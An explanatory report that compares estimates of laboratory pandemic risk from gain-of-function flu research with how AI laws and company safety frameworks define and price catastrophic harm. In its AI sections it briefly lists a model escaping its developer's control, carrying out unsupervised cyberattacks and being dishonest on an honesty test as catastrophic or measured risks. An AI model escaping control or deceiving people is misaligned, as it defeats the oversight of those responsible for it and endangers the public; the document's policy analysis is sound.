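In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause and roughly calculated the risk per laboratory-year, meaning one laboratory working for one year.

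1. Chance of an infection. American laboratories that handle the most tightly controlled pathogens reported four staff infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, in about 2,044 laboratory-years. That is a chance of 0.2 per cent a year.

2. Chance that it spreads. One simulation of an infected flu researcher put the chance of losing control of the outbreak at 10 to 20 per cent. Simpler models gave anything from 5 to 60 per cent, and Lipsitch and Inglesby used this wider range.

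3. Chance of a pandemic. Multiplying 0.2 per cent by 5 and by 60 per cent gives about 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year, or once in 10,000 years to once in 1,000.

4. Deaths. Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population, then about 7 billion. A greatly weakened virus might kill 1 per cent of those infected, while H5N1 had killed almost 60 per cent of its known human cases. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave a toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion.

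5. Expected deaths. The result is 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory-year.

The lower death toll in step 4 looks like a slip. If 24 per cent of 7 billion people are infected and 1 per cent of those infected die, the toll is about 17 million, not 2 million. The final figure of 2,000 expected deaths fits the 17 million, since a 0.01 per cent chance of 2 million deaths gives only 200 expected deaths.

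Records from laboratories run by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases gave a higher estimate. The laboratories had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one for every 100 full-time worker-years. On that basis, Lipsitch and Inglesby expected between 10,000 and more than 10 million deaths for each full-time worker-year.

They called the calculation illustrative and said it might be wrong in either direction. The risk could be lower because most flu experiments of this kind take place in laboratories with extra precautions, and a virus that spreads between animals may not spread between people. It could be higher because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the infection rate look too low, and countries with weaker standards might take up the work.

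### Once in 33 billion years

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, had led one of the 2012 experiments. He objected in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, published in January 2015, that the American records cover ordinary laboratories and don't reflect the precautions taken in his own. None of the reported infections involved a virus. He also calculated the risk per person instead of per laboratory, and put the chance of infection at less than 1 in 70,000 a year for each of the ten people with access to his laboratory.

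Fouchier then reduced his estimate of the risk to account for each precaution in turn. The table shows how much each step lowers the estimate compared with Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

| Reason for the lower estimate | Risk divided by |
|---|---|
| Counts people, and assumes less than one viral infection | 14 |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after a possible exposure | 5 |
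| Less virus shed by vaccinated and treated staff | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 |
| All of these together | About 40 million |

Fouchier concluded that somebody in his laboratory would catch the virus less often than once in a million years, and would catch it and pass it on far less often than once in 33 billion years. He called this risk negligible. He gave no death toll of his own, but considered the tolls in the earlier estimate unrealistic.

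Three of the divisors are round numbers: 10 for the cabinets and working practices, 100 for reduced shedding and 100 for quarantine. Without them, the two sides' estimates would differ by a factor of about 400. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured the combined effect of the working practices, and assumed it was at least tenfold.

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called the factor of 10 arbitrary and said no data supported the factor for quarantine. From clinical studies, they estimated that vaccination and drugs would make an infected person five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times, and only if somebody noticed the infection early. They also accused Fouchier of counting some protections twice. Many of the laboratories in the American records already vaccinated their staff and treated suspected exposures,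 so the 0.2 per cent partly reflects those precautions.

The absence of viral infections is weaker evidence than Fouchier suggested. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a standard statistical rule that if an event has not been seen in a given number of laboratory-years, its yearly rate could still be as high as three divided by that number. For 2,044 laboratory-years this is 0.15 per cent, not far below the original 0.2 per cent. Accidental viral infections had also occurred in laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and many infections go unreported.

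A further weakness is that one mistake can defeat several precautions at once. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. Sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff at the first laboratory can't protect people at the laboratory that receives the material. If such a mistake infected somebody once in a million years, with a 5 per cent chance of a pandemic, it alone would be about 1,700 times as likely to start one as all the routes in Fouchier's highest estimate combined.

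Fouchier's figure is therefore not credible as an upper limit, even for a very careful laboratory. But Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures are probably too high for his laboratory. They agreed that a risk assessment should give it some credit for its precautions, and left impartial assessors to decide how much.

### The disagreement in dollars

The table converts both estimates to dollars using the US transport department's value of preventing a fatality (VPF), $13.2 million. Since Fouchier gave no death toll, it combines his probabilities with Lipsitch and Inglesby's tolls of 17 million and 1.4 billion deaths, and treats any spread beyond the infected worker as a pandemic.

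| Estimate for one laboratory-year | Expected deaths | Value at $13.2 million per death |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | 1.4 million | $18 trillion |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | 2,000 | $26 billion |
| Fouchier's probability, high | 0.042 | $550,000 |
| Fouchier's probability, low | 0.000042 | $550 |

A different VPF would change every row by the same proportion. Using the British pipeline figure of £2.5 million would divide them all by about four, which hardly matters because each row is at least several hundred times the next.

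The implied cost to avert a fatality (ICAF) changes just as drastically. Suppose a laboratory could cut its risk by 90% for $10 million a year. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate, the measure would prevent 1,800 expected deaths a year at about $5,600 each, so the laboratory should pay for it. On Fouchier's high estimate, it would prevent 0.038 expected deaths a year at about $265 million each. That is 20 times the VPF, so an operator using UKOPA's limit of 10 times the VPF could refuse the measure. An analyst has to settle the dispute about probabilities before judging whether the measure is worth its cost.

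HSE's line for large accidents would separate the two sides similarly. Extended to 17 million deaths, far beyond its intended use, it permits such an accident once in 1.7 billion years. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, a laboratory would cause one about 170,000 times more often than that, while by Fouchier's it would comply.

### What the commissioned study could and couldn't count

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to analyse the risks and benefits. The contract was worth $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised on the study's design. NIH commissioned a separate ethical analysis (NSABB, 2016).

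Gryphon also had too few accident records. It knew of no infections in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years, but couldn't tell whether there had been none or it lacked the reports. According to Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, Gryphon said its method couldn't produce absolute rates of infection. The method could compare different kinds of laboratory, because people spill things or slip with scissors equally often whatever the pathogen. By this comparison, a laboratory with the precautions used for SARS would have about 3% as many infections as one working on seasonal flu.

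Gryphon still gave a tentative estimate of the absolute risk. If three infections had gone unnoticed in those 100 laboratories, a pandemic might start once every 750 to 5,000 years. Three infections in 20 years is 0.15 a year, and in Gryphon's models each infection had about a 0.4 per cent chance of causing a pandemic. Multiplying the two gives one pandemic about every 1,700 years.

Klotz, a critic of the research, used these numbers to estimate the deaths from work on bird flu that spreads through the air:

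- Infections: 3 in 2,000 laboratory-years × 0.03 = 0.0045 per cent a year
- Pandemics: 0.0045 per cent × 0.4 per cent = 1 in 5.6 million a year
- Deaths in a pandemic: 7.3 billion people × 25 per cent infected × 5 per cent killed = about 90 million
- Expected deaths: about 16.4 per laboratory-year

At $13.2 million per death, this comes to about $216 million a year. Klotz thought the true figure might be 50 times higher, because Gryphon assumed that an infection must cause a local outbreak before it can cause a pandemic. Klotz argued that even without this correction, no ethics board would approve a study of human volunteers that was expected to kill 16 people a year. Klotz wanted a ban, which would limit the activity regardless of the price put on its risk.

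Klotz also warned that the long intervals in Gryphon's findings could make dangerous work seem safe. One pandemic per 5.6 million laboratory-years, with 90 million deaths, would mean an average of about 16 deaths per laboratory-year, which may not be negligible.

Gryphon described the benefits but did not quantify them, because nobody knows in advance what an experiment will reveal. The omission matters because the research might save lives. Fouchier pointed out that natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years, far more often than anyone expects a laboratory to cause one. If each killed a million people, they would cause about 33,000 deaths a year on average. Research that prevented 6 per cent of those deaths would offset the 2,000 in Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate.

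Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that, to judge the experiments fairly, they should be compared with safer flu research that the same money could buy. They also saw a contradiction in Fouchier's defence. If viruses that spread between ferrets are often harmless to people, the experiments are less dangerous but also less useful for predicting which natural viruses will cause a pandemic. If only a quarter of the laboratory strains were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter, but at least three in four warnings based on such strains would be false alarms.

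### Adding the danger to the price of a grant

*Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) proposes a way to avoid putting a number on a research project's benefits. An independent assessor would estimate the expected damage, and the funder would add it to the project's cost. Reviewers already compare projects whose benefits are uncertain, so they could judge whether a risky one was worth its full cost. Scientists would also have a financial reason to find safer methods.

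The proposal doesn't include a price per laboratory-year, but the earlier estimates show how the charge would affect a project's cost. A project that needs $1 million a year would cost $1.55 million on Fouchier's high estimate, $217 million on Klotz's and about $26 billion on Lipsitch and Inglesby's low one. A funder might pay the first price for excellent science, but would surely refuse the other two. In practice, the charge could stop the research as effectively as a ban, but it is not a tolerability limit, because a funder with enough money could still go ahead.

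One version of the plan would make a laboratory legally liable for the damage from an accident even if it had not been negligent, and would require it to buy insurance. This would cover accidents like the one at Pirbright, a British research site where poorly maintained drains caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2007. According to Farquhar and colleagues, prosecutors could not show that any particular party had been negligent, so governments, farmers and shoppers bore the cost.

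Liability without insurance would do little, because a laboratory can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers call an institution that can't pay the damages it owes "judgment-proof". Take a university with $1 billion and a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of starting a pandemic that kills 17 million people. The deaths are worth about $224 trillion, more than the world produces in a year, so the expected cost is over $20 billion a year. But the university can lose at most $1 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100,000 a year.

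An insurer has more money and a reason to estimate the risk well, since it loses money if the premium is too low. The Institute for Law & AI adds that insurers often reduce risk themselves, because safer customers cost them less. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how people drive.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recognised that insurers might refuse to cover this risk. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would bankrupt even the largest reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers. The market would also be small, so modelling the risk might cost more than insurers would earn from selling policies. The government could pay for the model, but insurers would still lack accident records.

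In the other version, which needs no insurers, a public body would estimate the expected deaths, convert them into money using the value of a statistical life, and charge the laboratory. The charge could also cover deliberate misuse, which Gryphon considered at least as large a risk as accidents. Liability works badly for misuse because a court might never establish which published paper helped an attacker. But an official assessor has no money at stake, and laboratories or politicians might press for a convenient estimate.

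Both versions have side effects. A laboratory that expects its premium to rise after an accident has a reason to hide the accident, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding such increases. Research might move to countries that don't charge for risk. Universities would also face a new expense, but the government could offset it by increasing science budgets, and dangerous projects would still be more expensive than safe ones.

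### What a liability cap leaves out

Farquhar and colleagues suggest capping liability for losses too large for any insurer to cover, as the United States does for its nuclear industry. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made nuclear operators liable regardless of fault and required them to buy as much insurance as the market offered. It also capped their liability. Operators must now jointly cover more than $10 billion of damage beyond their individual policies, but they need not set the money aside in advance, so a severe accident could leave the whole industry with a large bill at once.

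A liability cap gives victims a known source of money, but *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that it does not limit the harm itself. At $13.2 million per death, a $10 billion cap would cover about 760 deaths. An operator with that cap has no financial reason to care whether an accident kills 1,000 people or 10 million.

With the same cap, the insurer of the university above would expect to pay out $1 million a year instead of more than $20 billion. The university would still save money by making a pandemic less likely, but not by working on a less deadly virus, unless that brought the damage below $10 billion. Farquhar and colleagues accept that regulators would then have to manage the most extreme risks, because the premium would no longer reflect them.

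Kierans and colleagues draw another lesson for AI from nuclear law, which holds an operator liable for harm that outsiders cause if it failed to take adequate security measures. They argue that AI companies should likewise stay responsible when other people misuse their systems. This would help a court decide who pays after an attack, though someone would still have to show that the attacker used a particular company's model.

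### Asking insurers to cost an AI disaster

The US government already makes insurers estimate losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risks.

The terrorism programme began in 2002, when insurers had little experience from which to price another attack like that of September 11. Certain insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover. After an attack, they pay claims up to a deductible based on their premiums, and if losses exceed a set threshold, the government pays most of the rest. If the industry's total losses are below a level set by law, the government must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later premiums.

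Since 2016 the Treasury has also run a yearly "data call":

1. Officials write a detailed scenario. In 2026, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and tells insurers to assume that cloud service returns within a week.

2. Each insurer estimates its losses, including property damage and disability claims. Participation has been compulsory since 2017, except for insurers with less than $10 million in relevant premiums, and at least 90 per cent respond.

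3. The insurer works out how much it would pay itself and how much would fall to the government.

4. A statistical agency combines the answers and sends the Treasury anonymous totals.

In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. The programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues argue that an AI version would be worth trying even if its estimates were rough, because writing the scenarios would prompt officials to think about countermeasures. They also point out that terrorism insurance seemed hopeless in 2001 and is now a working market.

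The exercise addresses the possibility that analysts may not have thought of the relevant AI disaster at all. This problem hardly arose in the pathogen dispute, where both sides knew the route to disaster, from an infected worker to a pandemic, and disagreed about the numbers. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this failure of foresight the central limitation of current risk analysis, and blame it partly on the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones.

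In a data call, the Treasury tells insurers to assume that the attack happens and estimate the damage. Calculating an expected loss also requires the probability of the attack, which they don't estimate. For an AI disaster that insurers think would cost $500 billion, the expected cost would be $5 billion a year if it happened once a century and $50 million a year if it happened once in 10,000 years. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the discipline of underwriting to make insurers give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. To do that, insurers would have to judge likelihood, as they do when they set a premium.

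Compulsory insurance would produce such a premium. Gabriel Weil, writing in AI Frontiers, wants AI developers to buy liability insurance so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments of the danger. The difficulty is again the size of the losses. Mike McGavick, a veteran insurance executive, told an industry audience that insurers lack the capital to cover catastrophic cyber risks and will need government backing (Carrier Management, 2026).

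Calculating an ICAF also requires an estimate of deaths, which differs from an insurer's estimate of losses. Insurers estimate what they would pay out, and the death of somebody without a policy may add nothing to the total. Even the $240 billion nuclear case equals the value of only about 18,000 deaths at $13.2 million each. An AI exercise meant to inform a price per death averted would need a separate estimate of deaths, including those in countries where the participating insurers do no business.

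Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI disasters, unlike an explosion at known coordinates, might be global and set off further disasters. Officials writing an AI scenario would have to decide where the chain of disasters ends, just as the Treasury decides that cloud service returns within a week. Ending it early would leave the largest losses out of the estimate, but insurers would have little experience to guide them in estimating losses from a longer chain.

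## Deaths and dollars in AI laws and company safety frameworks

California and New York both define an AI catastrophe by a number of people and a sum of money. California's law, usually called SB 53, dates from September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only three kinds of incident count:

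- The model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

New York initially set a higher threshold for the number of people harmed. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as first signed in December 2025, covered harm to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion of damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The legislature then replaced the text, and the new version was signed on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The new version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible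 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the headline of *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Under both laws, a fall in the value of equity is not property damage. If an accident cut a company's market value by $1 billion but harmed nobody and destroyed nothing, the loss would not count.

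In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which uses the same two figures. The table shows the damage in each text divided by the number of people, a rate that none of the texts contains.

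| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Implied rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier draft of SB 53 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 as enacted (September 2025) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| RAISE Act as first signed (December 2025) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
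| Anthropic's draft federal bill (October 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million |

The first row comes from a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. Between that draft and the final act, California cut the number of people from 100 to 50 and kept the damage at $1 billion, which made the law stricter and doubled the implied rate to $20 million. Keeping 100 people and halving the damage to $500 million would also have made the law stricter, but the rate would have fallen to $5 million. The implied rate is therefore a poor measure of how much legislators value a life, because it can rise or fall as the law gets stricter.

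### Why $20 million a person is not an ICAF

An implied cost to avert a fatality (ICAF) is the cost of a safeguard divided by the deaths it prevents. The SB 53 rate isn't an ICAF, although it looks like one and isn't far from the $13.2 million that the US transport department uses as its value of preventing a fatality (VPF). The $1 billion is damage from an incident and the 50 people are the victims of one, so neither figure depends on what a safeguard costs or how well it works.

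The two figures are also alternatives, so they don't work like an ordinary exchange rate. Suppose an incident kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property. At $20 million a person, the total harm would be $1.7 billion, well above the dollar threshold. But the incident isn't catastrophic under the law's definition, because it falls short of both thresholds and the law does not add deaths and damage together.

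The definition doesn't specify a probability either. It covers any "foreseeable and material risk" of a large enough incident. If one model had a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an incident that killed 60 people, and another had a 1 in a million chance, their expected deaths would be 0.6 and 0.00006 a year. A safeguard that cost $10 million a year and eliminated the risk would have an ICAF of about $17 million for the first model and $167 billion for the second. A company should probably buy it for the first and could refuse it for the second, but both incidents are equally severe under SB 53. Only the word "material" might distinguish the two risks, and the act doesn't attach a number to it.

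HSE also set its limit on large industrial accidents at 50 people, but it counted only deaths and added a maximum frequency of once in 5,000 years. Without that frequency, the limit would not specify how much risk a site may run.

Because SB 53 and the RAISE Act count a serious injury the same as a death, the $20 million is a rate per person killed or seriously injured. The draft checklist for British chemical plants valued a death at £1.25 million and a serious injury at £140,000, or about 11 per cent as much. On that scale, 50 serious injuries are equivalent to 5.6 deaths, and dividing $1 billion by 5.6 gives about $179 million per death. If 10 of the 50 people died and the other 40 were seriously injured, the rate would be about $69 million. The implied rate per death therefore ranges from $20 million to $179 million, depending on how many of the 50 die.

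Counting injuries also means that much less deadly incidents can pass the 50-person threshold. The checklist's example of an explosion that kills 20 people and seriously injures 40 would be large enough.

The definition also doesn't distinguish between death tolls above its threshold, so an attack that kills 51 people and a pandemic that kills a billion are both catastrophic. An analyst who adds up expected deaths would treat the pandemic as about 20 million times worse.

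### What the severity figures trigger

In California, the figures determine what a company must write about and report. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, using thresholds it sets itself, and what safeguards it then applies. It must review those safeguards when deciding whether to deploy the model.

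When a catastrophic risk has caused harm, California requires the developer to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, and New York requires a report within 72 hours. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Violations include a developer breaking its own framework, but a developer that sets a lenient threshold and keeps to it has not broken its framework, even if the risk is high.

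SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department does not have to recommend updates to the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. New York's new AI office can recommend changes to any part of New York's law from 2028.

### The same figures as a condition for blocking a model

Anthropic's draft bill makes the figures part of the test for blocking a model. The government could do so only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm on that scale, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Federal officials would also have to establish that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, Novara Media reports.

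The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that the court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the bill doesn't direct the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

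Under the draft bill, the cost of stopping would still count even after officials had shown that more than 50 people were in imminent danger. This is almost the reverse of HSE's scheme, in which cost hardly matters once a risk is above the upper limit.

The bill would also leave the court to decide how likely the harm has to be. Suppose the evidence pointed to a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model would help somebody start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. That is 10,000 expected deaths, but a judge might reasonably doubt whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is "imminent". The Commerce Department couldn't settle this by issuing a rule because the bill, as Hashim notes, never lets it set a standard for what counts as a safe model.

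Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the threshold came directly from California law, and accepted that it was probably time to reconsider it. His statement appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Californian origin is a weak defence, because a high threshold in California means that companies have less to report, while in the draft bill it would prevent the government from stopping a model expected to kill 30 people.

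Cimino also wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent occupational safety or chemical risks. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, rejected the comparison. He argued that those are ordinary dangers where people weigh harms against benefits, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

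Mowshowitz is right that an irreversible loss calls for faster action. He adds that under American workplace law, officials can already get a temporary court order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer. But British chemical regulation has never relied only on weighing costs against benefits, and its upper limit on risk would support his case better than Anthropic's.

Anthropic (2026) had published a broader proposal in June, the *Advanced AI Framework*, which recommends California's definition of catastrophic risk and describes several ways to block or deter unsafe models. In one of them, an agency could act if the developer's own risk assessment or an independent evaluator found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", even with safeguards working. This is closer to a tolerability limit because it concerns the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic doesn't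 define "significant" with a number, so two evaluators who agreed that the risk was 1 in 10,000 a year could still disagree about whether to report a violation.

### Capability thresholds

AI companies mostly decide when a model needs stronger protection by testing what it can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025, nine of which used capability thresholds (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

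A capability threshold is like a rule that any site storing more than a certain amount of chlorine must fit shut-off valves. Inspectors can apply such a rule by measuring the tank, without estimating how often it will leak. The table shows the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in five companies' 2025 frameworks, using METR's quotations and a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI.

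| Company and date | What crosses the threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | Stronger safeguards on use and on security |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Giving novices meaningful help to create known threats | Safeguards before deployment |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helping people with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Mitigation, or no deployment until the company has addressed the risk |
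| Meta, July 2025 | Significant help towards a catastrophic scenario | No release |
| xAI, August 2025 | Answering 1 in 20 or more restricted questions | No specific safeguard attached |

Meta has a further threshold, at which it stops development, for a model that could "uniquely enable" a complete catastrophic scenario.

OpenAI's framework shows how the threshold and the safeguards fit together:

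1. Describe the danger. OpenAI writes a threat model, which is an account of how somebody could use an AI model to cause severe harm. An internal safety group reviews and approves it.

2. Set the threshold. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats. Novices are people with basic relevant technical training, and the help must go beyond what they could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

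3. Test the model. Testers try to draw out the model's abilities and compare the results with the threshold.

4. Add safeguards. A model at the High level needs security controls during development. OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

5. Check the next level. A model is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could be connected to equipment and complete the engineering of a biological threat without human help. It then needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to deploy it.

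In step 4, OpenAI decides how much risk is acceptable, and the decision depends on how it interprets the word "sufficiently". Suppose a filter stops 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and a better one would stop 99 per cent but would also block many legitimate biologists. OpenAI can't use the threshold to choose between them, because the threshold only determines whether a filter is required. A chemical engineer would calculate the ICAF of the better filter. To do the same, OpenAI would need to know how many novices would attempt an attack, how many would succeed and how many people would die.

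According to METR, OpenAI once described its deep research tool, before adding safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That is a good reason to prepare safeguards, but the description could be true whether the world has ten would-be attackers or ten thousand. Expected deaths would be a thousand times higher with ten thousand, given the same success rate and death toll per attack.

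Capability thresholds still have an advantage because companies can test a model's capabilities before releasing it. An experiment can show whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, but there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a frequency. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds on similar grounds, as a flexible approach while understanding of how to assess these risks is still "nascent".

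### The starting point for measuring added danger

Several of these rules count only marginal risk, the risk that a deployment adds. The size of that risk depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world that has no generative AI. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model).

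Suppose the yearly chance of a successful attack was 1 per cent before such models existed. A rival's model has already raised it to 3 per cent, and a new model would raise it to 3.1 per cent. The new model is part of an increase of 2.1 percentage points since before such models existed, but it adds 0.1 points to today's risk, about a twentieth as much.

If added risk were measured from today's level, each company in a series could claim to add very little while the total kept rising. An older baseline prevents this, but it can distort an ICAF calculation. Withholding the new model would prevent only the last 0.1 percentage points of risk, since the rival's model would still be available. Dividing the cost of a delay by the full 2.1 points would make the delay look 21 times as cost-effective as it is.

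Meta's threshold for stopping development is more exposed to this problem, because a model can hardly "uniquely" enable an attack if a competitor's model enables it too. Meta's lower threshold reduces the problem by barring the release of a model that gives significant help towards a catastrophic scenario, even if other models give the same help.

### Whether any company states an acceptable chance of mass death

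The Future of Life Institute compared five frameworks from 2025, and none of them defines a threshold as an acceptable probability of mass death. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest. Its term "expected harm" resembles the expected deaths that chemical engineers calculate, but its threshold includes no figure for how much additional expected harm is too much.

xAI has figures, but they are scores on tests. Its models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Neither score can be read as a chance of disaster. If a model answered 1 in 20 restricted questions at random, somebody who asked 20 of them would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Whether that answer helped to kill anyone would depend on the question and on the person. The Future of Life Institute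 adds that xAI did not link its thresholds to any particular threat or safeguard.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used the language of acceptable risk more directly than most, promising not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Its capability thresholds were meant to mark that boundary. But according to the Future of Life Institute, the company also said that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It kept a more detailed list of worrying capabilities and shared it only with selected organisations. Keeping the list private is understandable because it might help an attacker, but this prevents outsiders from judging whether the boundary is in the right place.

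Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has chapters on risk reports and outside review of them. The research organisation GovAI concludes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the reports make the company more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

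The new policy still uses capability thresholds. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified the one for AI that doubles the rate of progress in AI research. This threshold is even less directly tied to deaths than the weapons thresholds, because an analyst would have to estimate what the faster research led to before counting any deaths.

Risk reports would be a natural place to publish expected deaths. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic says a report should assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and a reader should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk from public information. A company could meet that standard with a word such as "low", but readers who agree on the word may have very different probabilities in mind, and they would have no number with which to calculate an ICAF.

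### What the European code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the American laws by addressing whether a risk is acceptable. It also covers more kinds of harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts the high casualty and damage figures in American bills with the European approach, which includes disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

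Under Measure 4.1 of the code, which METR quotes, a company that signs must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. It must define them in terms of what a model can do, and may also use estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies must also explain how they use the thresholds to decide whether to accept a risk, and justify why this keeps people safe. They must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail. For example, if a company considered a model too dangerous at a score of 60 per cent on a test, and the test could be wrong by 10 points, the company might act at 50 per cent.

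A safety margin, like the proportion factor in British safety law, makes a company err on the side of caution, but it applies to the danger rather than to money. A signatory could comply with Measure 4.1 without stating how many expected deaths it would accept or comparing the cost of a safeguard with the deaths the safeguard prevents.

The Future of Life Institute compared the five companies' 2025 frameworks with the measure and found large gaps. It found no clear link between Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds and particular tests, which makes it hard to call the thresholds measurable. OpenAI had not explained how it chose its thresholds. Google DeepMind matched its misuse thresholds to recommended security levels and gave reasons, but left out the details of the analysis behind the thresholds. Meta withheld its breakdown of how an attack might work, for security reasons. xAI's thresholds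 were the easiest to measure but had the weakest connection to any actual disaster. The institute found no public safety framework for three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

This comparison assesses the companies' existing frameworks, and a company might tell the European authorities more than it publishes. Still, the comparison suggests that requiring a measurable threshold isn't enough to get a meaningful one. A company can measure how often a model refuses to answer questions much more easily than how many people the model might kill.

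The White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, may lead to an American standard. The standards due under it have not yet appeared, so nobody can check whether they include a limit on risk.

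## Proposals for a numerical limit on frontier AI risk

Several groups of researchers want companies or regulators to state the maximum acceptable probability that a frontier AI model will cause mass death. Most would borrow the number, or the method of choosing it, from industries that already have such limits. They disagree about whether the cost of safeguards should affect the limit.

### Limits borrowed from other industries

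The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed numerical limits in 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling* compares Anthropic's original safety policy with British government guidance. Under that policy, Anthropic assigned its models to safety levels with progressively stricter safeguards, and counted an event as catastrophic if it killed at least 1,000 people. IAPS wanted each level to have a limit on how often such an event could happen.

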